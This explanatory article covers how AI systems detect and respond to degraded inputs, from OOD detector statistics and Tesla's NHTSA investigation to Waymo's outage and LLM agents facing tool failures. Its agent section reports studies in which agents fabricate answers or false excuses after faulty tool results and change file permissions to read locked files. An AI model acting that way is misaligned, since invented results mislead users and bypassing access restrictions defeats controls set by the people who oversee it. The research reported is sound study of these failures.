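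P(impaired | alarm) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)) = 0.00095 / 0.0509 = 1.9%

At 30 frames a second, this detector raises about three false alarms every two seconds. If it checked once a second, its false-alarm rate would have to be no higher than 1 in 360,000 checks for a driver to see at most one false alarm in 100 hours.

An alarm that is right 2 percent of the time is still informative, because it makes an impaired frame about 19 times as likely as before. There are about 53 false alarms for each real one, so reacting is worthwhile only if ignoring a real fault does more than 53 times as much harm as reacting to a false alarm. Easing off the accelerator might meet that condition, but braking hard on a motorway would not.

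Requiring several flagged frames in a row raises the share of correct alarms dramatically, if the detector's mistakes are independent. The table assumes that an impairment lasts for all the frames in question:

| Rule | Impairments caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged frame | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Two in a row, independent mistakes | 90% | 0.25% | 27% |
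| Three in a row, independent mistakes | 86% | 0.0125% | 87% |
| Three in a row, repeated false alarms | 86% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

Mistakes on neighbouring frames are rarely independent. A white lorry that looks like fog in one frame still looks like fog a thirtieth of a second later. If each false alarm has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, as in the bottom row, the false-alarm rate for three frames in a row is 5% × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2%, and nearly all the benefit of requiring three is lost.

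A formula from statistics shows how little a longer run of similar frames adds. If every pair among n frames has a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces random error only as much as this number of independent frames would:

n_effective = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between frames is 0.8, one second of video at 30 frames per second is equivalent to 1.24 independent frames, and adding more frames with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1.25. Frames taken further apart are less correlated, but collecting them takes longer. Three frames spaced two seconds apart span four seconds, in which a car at 30 metres a second travels 120 metres.

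Missed detections also repeat. If the detector misses a certain kind of glare in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison with radar, therefore often helps more than adding frames, provided the two checks do not fail for the same reason.

### The wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better tuning cannot remove the underlying cause of errors in common OOD detectors. Softmax and energy scores measure whether the model is unsure which of its known labels to choose, and Mahalanobis distance measures whether the features are far from those in training. None of these measures whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

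In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown images of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features it computed for the two largely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

Confusion between labels causes the opposite mistake. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard dataset, show several objects, so a model is reasonably unsure which one to name. These photographs are ordinary inputs for that model, but scores based on uncertainty separated them from images of unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

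Li and colleagues estimated how much better any feature-based detector could do by training a simple classifier on both the familiar and the unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier had an error of more than 5 percent on a difficult test. Existing detectors did considerably worse because they could not identify which features mattered. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best features for one set of unfamiliar images were often bad for another.

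The usual remedies have their own problems:

- An ensemble trains several models and treats disagreement between them as doubt. With more training data the models agree more, even on objects none of them has learned.
- Outlier exposure trains a model to be unsure about a collection of odd images. It improved detection on most tests of unfamiliar objects but cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects with a changed appearance.
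- An extra "anything else" label works when the examples resemble what turns up later. A model trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", caught bottles and cans but did badly on hamsters and mice.

Learning the distribution of ordinary data directly is also not enough to determine the best detector. Suppose ordinary readings from a sensor average 0 and readings from a faulty one average 2. Under an accurate model of the ordinary readings, −2 and +2 are equally unusual. The best detector for this fault flags only high readings, but nobody could know that without data on the fault.

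Detection is impossible without some assumptions. In 2022 the computer scientist Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no learning method can succeed for every combination of ordinary and out-of-distribution data. One obstacle is that the two kinds of data can overlap, as when a covered lens and a dark cupboard produce the same black frame. Fang's team also proved that detection can be learned under certain restrictions, for example when the two kinds never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the model is flexible enough.

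These objections apply most strongly to detectors meant to catch anything new. Developers have a much better idea of what an impaired camera produces, because darkness, fog, glare, dirt and blur recur. They can photograph or simulate these conditions and train a detector on the results. Li and colleagues found that an extra label works in this situation. Such a detector may still miss a fault that nobody thought of, and simulated fog may differ from real fog.

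### The Invisible Gorilla effect

A detector's performance can also depend on whether a fault resembles the objects the model was trained to look at. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that subtle marks were harder to detect the more they stood out from the training images, the opposite of what one would expect. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

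In one study, researchers trained models to classify skin lesions on photographs without pen marks, then tested detectors on photographs with ink. Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5 percent higher AUROC for red ink, which is closer in color to the reddish-brown lesions, than for black ink. The study covered 40 detectors and 7 benchmarks, and most detectors did worse when the mark was unlike the lesion or other object of interest.

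Anthony and colleagues tested whether the gap arose only because the red marks appeared in different pictures. They recoloured the colour charts that doctors sometimes place beside a lesion, and the gap remained. In another test, they added squares covering 1 percent of the image to chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright. Detectors found bright squares more easily than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new models, the detectors found dark squares more easily.

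The missed marks matter, because purple ink lowered the models' accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9.

When the marks differed in colour from the lesion, feature-based detectors lost 7.1 AUROC points on average and detectors based on the model's output lost 1.5. The smaller loss is a weak reason to prefer output-based detectors, because several feature-based detectors still scored above 0.9 on colour charts that differed in colour from the lesion, while no output-based detector reached 0.8. On ink that differed in colour from the lesion, the best detector in each group scored about 0.75.

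The likely explanation is that measures such as Mahalanobis distance give less weight to differences in features that vary a lot in training. Colour varies a lot within the training images, so a large change in colour counts as a small distance, like the difference of 4 that shrank to 1 in the earlier example. Anthony and colleagues found some support for this, as the directions in feature space that best separated the ink colours also tended to be those with the most variation in training (a correlation of 0.47). Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors. Varying the colours during training had mixed results, and strong variation lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

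Larger colour charts, which covered at least a tenth of the picture, were easy to detect in any colour. The study also left out general-purpose models trained on internet data, and it tested ink, charts and squares rather than camera faults. Still, a team that tests its dirt detector on only one colour of mud could easily overestimate how well it works.

### Monitors in layers

Safety assurance engineers do not expect an OOD detector to catch every input the model cannot handle. They write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues treat OOD detection as one part of the safety case, alongside requirements for each component, separate training and test data, independent testing and a plan for responding to alerts.

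Each layer addresses a different kind of failure. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a car designed for Europe that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for, so a location check could exclude it without analysing the image. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training data may contain too few examples of it, and an OOD detector might catch it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that was well represented in the data. Such a sign isn't unusual, so only a check on the model's answers can help.

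A check for inputs the model cannot handle can look for implausible output. Dario and colleagues describe a published monitor that checks an object detector's output for labels of abnormal size or position, objects whose label keeps changing, and objects that suddenly vanish. If a pedestrian disappears from the middle of an empty road between two frames, something has gone wrong, whatever the cause.

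Layers multiply protection only when they fail independently. A developer can convincingly argue that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is only one layer if they have measured how often all the layers fail together. Otherwise, they may just be spreading responsibility across the layers. Dario and colleagues observe that research on the different kinds of monitoring has largely developed separately, and that no single approach covers all the threats.

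### Tesla's low-visibility detector

The best-documented failure of such a monitor on public roads is probably in Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to supervise. The US road-safety agency NHTSA has been investigating the failure since 2024.

According to NHTSA, when Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it developed a "degradation detection system" to recognise when the cameras could no longer see well enough. On 28 November 2023, a car using FSD was involved in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to the agency on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the detector the next day.

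In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles, prompted by four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

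The alleged defect is that the system warned drivers late or not at all before these crashes. NHTSA says the system fails to detect its degraded state and warn the driver appropriately in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes like these, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

According to Tesla's own analysis, the updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time, which does not mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version, and in March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

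Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, so the true number of crashes may be higher. NHTSA cannot judge how good the detector is from crash records alone. Those records leave out drives on which the detector warned in time and the driver took over, so even an excellent detector would look bad. To calculate a detection rate, NHTSA needs to know how often visibility was poor and how often the detector reacted.

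In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, NHTSA asks for the detector's thresholds and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and cases where it correctly raised no alarm. The agency also asks how many training images showed fog, glare or dust. It wants to know how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages.

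Several of NHTSA's requests deal with the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The agency asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those changes led to more misses. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Both the detection changes and the softer alert may be justified, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, but an alert without a chime gives less help to a driver who has looked away.

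NHTSA also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Its contents are not public, but Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) guesses from the title that the document shows radar catching what cameras miss.

Tesla says FSD is an assistance system whose driver must pay attention and intervene when necessary. *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (Malay Mail, 2026) reported that the company did not immediately respond to Reuters when NHTSA upgraded the investigation. According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" method eliminates degradation from glare. In private messages that Electrek published, Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution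 radar would be better than cameras alone, but argued that no such radar existed, which Electrek disputes.

The argument about the driver's responsibility depends on the driver knowing when to step in. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. Tesla's public statements may have made this less clear. The letter lists 15 statements for the company to justify or correct, including a claim that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions" and Musk's statement that it can operate in all conditions.

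Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the camera-based check that the driver is watching the road does not activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun could therefore impair the outward cameras and the driver monitoring at once, by dazzling the cameras and prompting the driver to put on sunglasses.

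Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the radar document, the details of each crash and the reduction of false alarms, but left the deadline for the detector's error counts unchanged. Those counts may not become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for all of an earlier answer, so no public version of it exists. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents then on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained requests for redaction.

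The investigation still appears to be open in December 2026. Digital Trends, writing after a separate Tesla crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as an engineering analysis and lists no resulting recall.

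## Reduced modes, handover and safe stops

An alarm about a fogged camera is useful only if the system has a safe response ready and enough time to carry it out. The response may be a reduced mode (a planned way of operating with fewer functions or at lower speed), a handover to a person, or a stop.

### From start-up to recovery

A robot's control program can prepare for the loss of a sensor in six steps:

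1. List the devices. The program compares the cameras, depth sensors, motors and network links it finds with those the robot should have.
2. Test them. A camera can answer a status request and still send black frames, so the test needs a real reading of something known, such as a marker on the robot's own arm.
3. Choose the most capable mode whose devices all passed.
4. Watch for changes while the robot works.
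5. Switch modes when a device fails, after bringing the current movement to a safe end.
6. Recover. The program tests a returning device again before relying on it.

The modes themselves need planning in advance. The table shows an invented kitchen robot with a camera, a depth sensor, touch sensors in its hand, a small onboard model and a network link to a larger model:

| Mode | What the robot may do | What it may not do |
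|---|---|---|
| All sensors and network | All its normal tasks, at up to 1 m/s | Exceed its normal limits |
| No depth sensor | Drive at 0.2 m/s and pick up sturdy objects, using touch to confirm contact | Carry knives, glasses or hot liquids |
| No camera | Set down what it is holding on a surface the depth sensor finds, then stay put | Drive or pick anything up |
| No network | Finish familiar tasks with the onboard model | Start unfamiliar tasks or rely on remote help |

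Some combinations of failures need their own row in the table. If the camera and the depth sensor both fail, the robot can't find a surface to set a cup on, so the "no camera" instructions no longer work. The robot might have to hold the cup still and sound an alarm.

*KILVO* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working program that estimates a humanoid robot's position from a camera, a LiDAR, encoders that measure the leg joints, and an inertial sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. The program switches modes when the camera or LiDAR sends no data for 0.3 seconds, or when the much faster encoders send none for 0.05 seconds. It also switches when data arrives but is poor, for example when an image of a blank wall contains too few usable points.

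KILVO keeps mapping without the camera, but loses colour. If it loses the LiDAR, it also stops using the camera, because its image processing depends on the LiDAR's map. A list of working devices would not show that dependency. Losing the encoders reduces position updates from 1,000 to 10 a second.

Gao and colleagues tested the switching on a recording of a nine-minute walk. They deleted the camera data from 350 seconds onwards and the LiDAR data from 500 seconds. The final position estimate was wrong by 33 centimetres, compared with 1.3 centimetres with all the data. Most of the extra error came from drift in the leg and inertial measurements, so this mode suits a short walk to a safe place better than a long task. On another recording, they removed the encoder, LiDAR and camera data in turn for ten seconds each, and the final error was 1.7 centimetres. Because they cut the data from recordings,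 the tests don't show how a robot would have walked if it had been relying on the less accurate estimates.

### Switching back

A robot should need stronger evidence to leave a reduced mode than to enter it. Suppose it slows down when its estimate of visibility falls below 10 metres and speeds up again when the estimate rises above 10 metres. If the true visibility is exactly 10 metres and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre, about half the estimates fall on each side of the threshold. At one estimate a second, the robot changes speed about 1,800 times an hour.

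Now suppose it speeds up only when the estimate exceeds 14 metres. That requires an error of four standard deviations, which happens about once in nine hours. Engineers call this gap between thresholds hysteresis, and household thermostats use it too. The drawback is that a robot that has slowed down stays slow if visibility improves to a steady 12 metres, even though 12 metres would not have made it slow down.

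A delay before speeding up again is usually justified, because speeding up too soon may cause a collision, while staying slow for too long wastes time. Faults also come and go. A loose cable may work while the robot stands still and fail again when it moves, so the program can require 30 seconds of good data before switching back and double that period after each relapse. KILVO restores a sensor only after the robot's acceleration has settled, because its feet hitting the ground spoils measurements. Even so, KILVO switched back and forth in one corridor where the LiDAR data was intermittently poor.

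Recovery sometimes requires a mode that nobody planned. For example, Wu and colleagues mention a software patch for the Ingenuity helicopter's failed tilt sensor. Engineers had time to write and send the patch because the helicopter could wait on the ground, whereas a drone that loses a sensor in flight can use only the modes already on board.

### When to act and when to hand over

A model that is unsure can act on its answer or abstain and hand the decision to a person. Let p be the probability that its answer is right. Acting costs nothing if the answer is right and C_error if it is wrong, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_error. Handing over always costs C_handover, which includes the person's time and the delay. Acting is therefore at least as good when

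(1 − p) × C_error ≤ C_handover

Dividing by C_error and rearranging gives the rule:

Act only if p ≥ 1 − C_handover / C_error

If handing over carries a penalty of 5 and an error carries a penalty of 100, the model should act only when it is at least 95 percent likely to be right. At 98 percent, acting has an expected penalty of 2, which is less than 5. At 90 percent, the expected penalty is 10, so handing over is better.

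The rule fails when the model is overconfident, because the software has only the model's estimate of p. If the model reports 97 percent confidence but is right 80 percent of the time, the software lets it act, at an expected loss of 20 per decision instead of 5.

In the thickest fog of the earlier experiment, Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged 90 percent, but its accuracy was 25 percent. If the penalty for an error were 40 instead of 100, the confidence threshold for acting would be 87.5 percent, and a typical answer would pass it. The average penalty for acting would then be 30, six times the penalty for handing over. A developer can avoid this by replacing the model's stated confidence with its measured accuracy in similar conditions, such as the same visibility.

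The simple rule assumes the person is always right. If the person makes a mistake in 2 percent of cases, handing over costs 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7, and the threshold falls to 93 percent. The rule also assumes someone is available. If a long queue raises the cost of handing over to 50 and the model can't stop safely, it should act whenever it is at least 50 percent likely to be right.

Some systems set the threshold by workload rather than by the consequences of an error. *Toward Resilient Medical Multimodal AI*, by Hou, Moraros and colleagues, proposes sending a patient's case to a slower, more thorough model when uncertainty exceeds the 95th percentile for patients with complete data. This would limit referrals to about 5 percent of such patients, except that high-stakes cases, such as surgical planning, would always go to the slower model. The researchers have not yet evaluated this routing.

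### A simple controller in reserve

A robot can also hand over to simpler software. In the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system. A switch gives control to a simple, thoroughly checked backup before the complex controller can cause harm.

The switch has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. Suppose a learned model drives a warehouse robot at 2 m/s, and the simple controller can only brake. If the controller takes 0.1 seconds to respond and then slows the robot by 2 m/s every second, the robot travels 0.2 metres before braking and 1 metre while braking. The switch must therefore trigger while the nearest obstacle is at least 1.2 metres away.

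This arrangement lets engineers focus their safety checks on the switch and the simple controller, which are much easier to analyse than a model with billions of parameters. It works only if those two parts have reliable inputs. If the switch measures distance with the same fogged camera as the learned model, it may not trigger, so a separate distance sensor would be safer.

The simple controller also needs a safe state to bring the robot to. A wheeled robot can usually brake to a stop, but a humanoid that cuts power to its legs mid-step will fall over.

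### Stopping a car in time

The equivalent in driving is the minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings an automated car to a stable state with a low crash risk, called the minimal risk condition. The car might brake in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or leave the road at the next exit. Braking in the lane needs the fewest working sensors, but on a foggy motorway another vehicle may hit the stopped car from behind. Pulling onto the shoulder requires the car to detect traffic beside and behind it.

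Handing over to a person takes distance as well as time. Consider a car that travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes at a m/s²:

Stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car travels 12.5 metres before braking and 52.1 metres while braking, or about 65 metres in total. If a person first needs 5 seconds to take over, the car travels another 125 metres and stops after about 190 metres. If the car can detect obstacles only 100 metres ahead, a warning given on detection is too late for a handover, although automatic braking would still stop the car in time.

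Solving the same formula for v gives the highest speed at which the car can stop in time:

| Distance at which the car detects an obstacle | Top speed if the car brakes itself | Top speed if a person needs 5 s to take over |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 53 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 12 km/h |

On a slippery road that halves the braking deceleration to 3 m/s², the car in the first example needs about 117 metres to stop, even without a handover. A car whose detection range is shrinking should therefore slow down before asking the driver to take over. An attentive driver may need less than 5 seconds to take over, but a warning immediately before impact, as in some of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, leaves any driver almost no time to react.

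### The San Francisco power cut

Handover can also fail when too many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests caused a backlog.

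Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that some signals were dark from noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual level and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes where the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

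SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, though that figure probably counts stops rather than cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case.

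Waymo says demand for remote help exceeded capacity. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the company told a hearing the system was overwhelmed. About 70 people are on duty at any time to help the whole fleet, which had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the power cut. The size of the shortfall is unclear because Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times. CBS News also says the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, but in its filing Waymo attributes the slow replies to the number of requests.

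A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose 70 helpers each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 140. If 150 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than two minutes to reach a helper. Cars that stop at junctions also create congestion, which may lead to more requests.

Experts disagreed about the remedy. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for rules requiring backup remote operations. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection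 and that less human involvement would make them safer.

More helpers would shorten the queue, but no practical number covers every emergency, so each car also needs a safe action for when nobody answers. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the standard definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum requirement. Without one, a company could argue that a car waiting in a traffic lane meets the definition.

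Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a company director saying that cars in such an area no longer need to ask for help at dark signals. Information about the outage makes a car's judgement that a signal is dark more likely to be correct, and the queue of requests lengthens the wait for help. Under the abstention rule, both are reasons to proceed, provided the car can still detect cross traffic and pedestrians.

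A car can wait safely only for a limited time. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes Waymo cars that idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours. A car that may have to wait should keep enough charge to reach a parking space.

### Agents whose tools fail

Language-model agents face a similar choice when a database, website or connected device stops working. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) matches the main kinds of error to the right response. The agent should retry after a temporary error, correct the request if the error message shows a mistake in it, and stop and inform the user if it lacks permission.

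Agents often choose the wrong response. After a temporary error, five of six open models tested by Woo and colleagues retried in at most 37 percent of cases. Agents can also retry too often. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), agents called the same tool three or more times in a row after a fault in up to 22 percent of trials, although they rarely repeated exactly the same request.

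Hidden faults are harder to handle than visible ones. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 400 tasks with simulated tools. Some faults produced an error message, while others returned plausible but wrong data. The researchers counted a recovery if the agent retried successfully, found another route or correctly gave up on an impossible task. These are the average recovery rates when the prompt warned that tools might fail:

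| Fault | Error message | Plausible wrong data |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

Kraishan's results are consistent with this. Agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91 percent of trials where the tool returned an error message and 59 percent of trials where it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also did so in 27 percent of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the 59 percent were probably false alarms.

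Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured what agents finally told the user. They ran four agents on tasks with real files and databases and introduced faults in 2,100 runs. Every task had another route to the answer. The table shows the results for five of the nine faults:

| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Reported failure or gave no result |
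|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Malformed data | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Login required | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Agents rarely checked incomplete or malformed data by requesting it again. They repeated the request at most once in 91 percent of the runs with such data.

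DeepSeek-V4 gave wrong or unsupported answers in 6 percent of all runs with faults, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19 percent, although their shares of correct answers were similar, at 68 and 63 percent. Stronger models are available as of late 2026 and may do better.

Clear error messages can almost eliminate invented answers in simple lookups. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up values such as a bank balance with a tool that never returned a usable one. When the tool reported an error, the model never invented a value or a false excuse. When the tool reported success but blanked out the value, the model invented a value or an excuse in 45 percent of cases. Kaynar and colleagues found more wrong answers after clear errors, perhaps because their tasks had several steps and gave agents other data to misuse.

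Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest answers from 14.1 to 0.9 percent by requiring the model to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. But an instruction can't help if nothing in the data looks wrong. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent values, wrong answers became less common overall but stayed at about 40 percent when the data was incomplete.

Software that checks answers against the tools' output has the same limitation. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that looked for unsupported numbers, recalculated totals and used a stronger model to supervise the agent. It raised correct answers from 46 to 56 percent and cut wrong or unsupported ones from 17 to 11 percent. With incomplete data, wrong or unsupported answers fell proportionally less, from 38 to 32 percent, because a total calculated from half the rows still matches the data the agent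 received. A tool could reveal missing rows by sending the expected row count along with the data.

Retrying is also risky when a tool changes something. A payment request that times out may still have gone through, so a second request could charge the customer twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking the external system's state before retrying reduced such repeats, although the check can fail if its information is out of date.

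Another protection is an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. This works only if the agent sends the same key with each retry. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second, unneeded key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 reused the right key every time. Ordinary software can store the key and attach it to every retry, so the outcome doesn't have to depend on the model's choice.

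An agent may also get past a failure by removing a restriction. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success on files it had no permission to read rose from 10 to 82 percent. Changing the permissions helps if they were set by mistake, but if someone locked the file on purpose, the agent should stop and report that it has no access.

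## Running on less computing power than planned

The reduced modes and stopping distances in the previous section depend on the software running at its usual speed. Heat, busy servers and lost connections can slow it down. Many laptops also limit their power when unplugged, and developers release the same app for phones, some of which are several times faster than others.

### Heat and batteries

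Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, ran a small language model 20 times in a row on four devices, with a one-second pause between runs. They measured its speed in tokens (words or pieces of words) per second:

| Device | Fastest run | Sustained speed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 | 42% |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 | 15% |
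| Laptop with an RTX 4050 graphics chip, on battery | 138.9 | 131.7 | 5% |
| Raspberry Pi with a Hailo-10H AI chip | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0% |

The researchers tested one device of each kind, with different software on each, so comparing a device's two speeds is safer than comparing one device with another. The Samsung figure is also better than it would be in normal use, because they turned the screen off and fed in the prompt in small pieces to keep the phone cooler. The laptop did not overheat, but on battery its graphics chip drew only about 34 watts of a possible 75.

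*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) suggests that a phone switch to a smaller model when it reaches a set temperature. An app that waited for the iPhone to report a "Hot" state would switch far too late. The phone reported "Warm" by the third run, when most of the slowdown had already happened, and "Hot" only after about nine minutes.

The phone's heat indicator also lags as the phone cools. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), training speed fell from 166 tokens a second to between 83 and 89, mostly in the first few minutes. After training stopped, the speed recovered within minutes, but the heat indicator took 26 minutes to return to normal. An app can avoid both problems by measuring how fast its own model runs.

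Computers in vehicles have to work in hot places. Lu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *ThermE*, cite temperatures of 61 to 80 °C for car boots in direct sun. They ran a language model on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer common in robots, in a chamber at 48 °C. The first lasting slowdown came after 22 minutes, so a ten-minute test would have missed it. From 45 minutes on, the first word of a reply took 2.4 times as long to appear as it had earlier. The processor regained its speed only after a restart.

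One program predicts how much heat upcoming requests will produce and slows the chip before the chip's built-in protection does. In its developers' tests at 65 °C, the program missed its response-time targets for 5.7 percent of requests, compared with 12.3 percent for the best alternative tested.

### What delay does to a moving machine

A car at 25 m/s travels 1.25 metres between frames if its software processes 20 frames a second, and 5 metres if it processes 5 frames a second.

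An obstacle may come into view just after the camera takes a frame. The software must then wait for the next frame and process it before it can detect the obstacle. This takes up to 0.1 seconds at the higher rate and 0.4 seconds at the lower one. The extra 0.3 seconds adds 7.5 metres to the roughly 65 metres that the car in the earlier example needs to stop. A monitor that waits for several suspicious frames in a row also takes four times as long to raise an alarm.

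The delay is much worse if frames queue up. Suppose the camera still delivers 20 frames a second but the software processes only 5. After ten seconds, the software is working on a frame that is 7.5 seconds old, taken 188 metres back. The software should discard old frames and process the newest one.

Robot arms suffer too, as when they overshot in Cui and colleagues' simulations because commands came less often.

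### Anytime algorithms

An anytime algorithm keeps its best result so far and can return it whenever time runs out. A route planner, for example, can find a roundabout path quickly and then keep shortening it. The program only has to decide when to stop, and the deadline can change while the planner is running.

*Anytime ROS 2* (Teper, Kuhse and colleagues, 2026) added such algorithms to ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. ROS 2 normally lets a task run until it finishes, so the researchers split long tasks into blocks and had the software check for a stop request after each one. Small blocks wasted time on switching between tasks. But with blocks of 4,096 steps, one version of the planner sometimes had not finished its first block when the stop request came after 200 milliseconds, so it returned no path.

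They also tested a 22-layer object detector that can output detections before the final layer. On 191 images with traffic lights, the quality of its detections stayed at about 80 percent of the final level from layer 8 to layer 14, then jumped to 97 percent at layer 15. Stopping once the detector was confident enough did not reduce the total running time, probably because producing and checking the intermediate results also took time. But these results give a robot something to use if the deadline arrives early.

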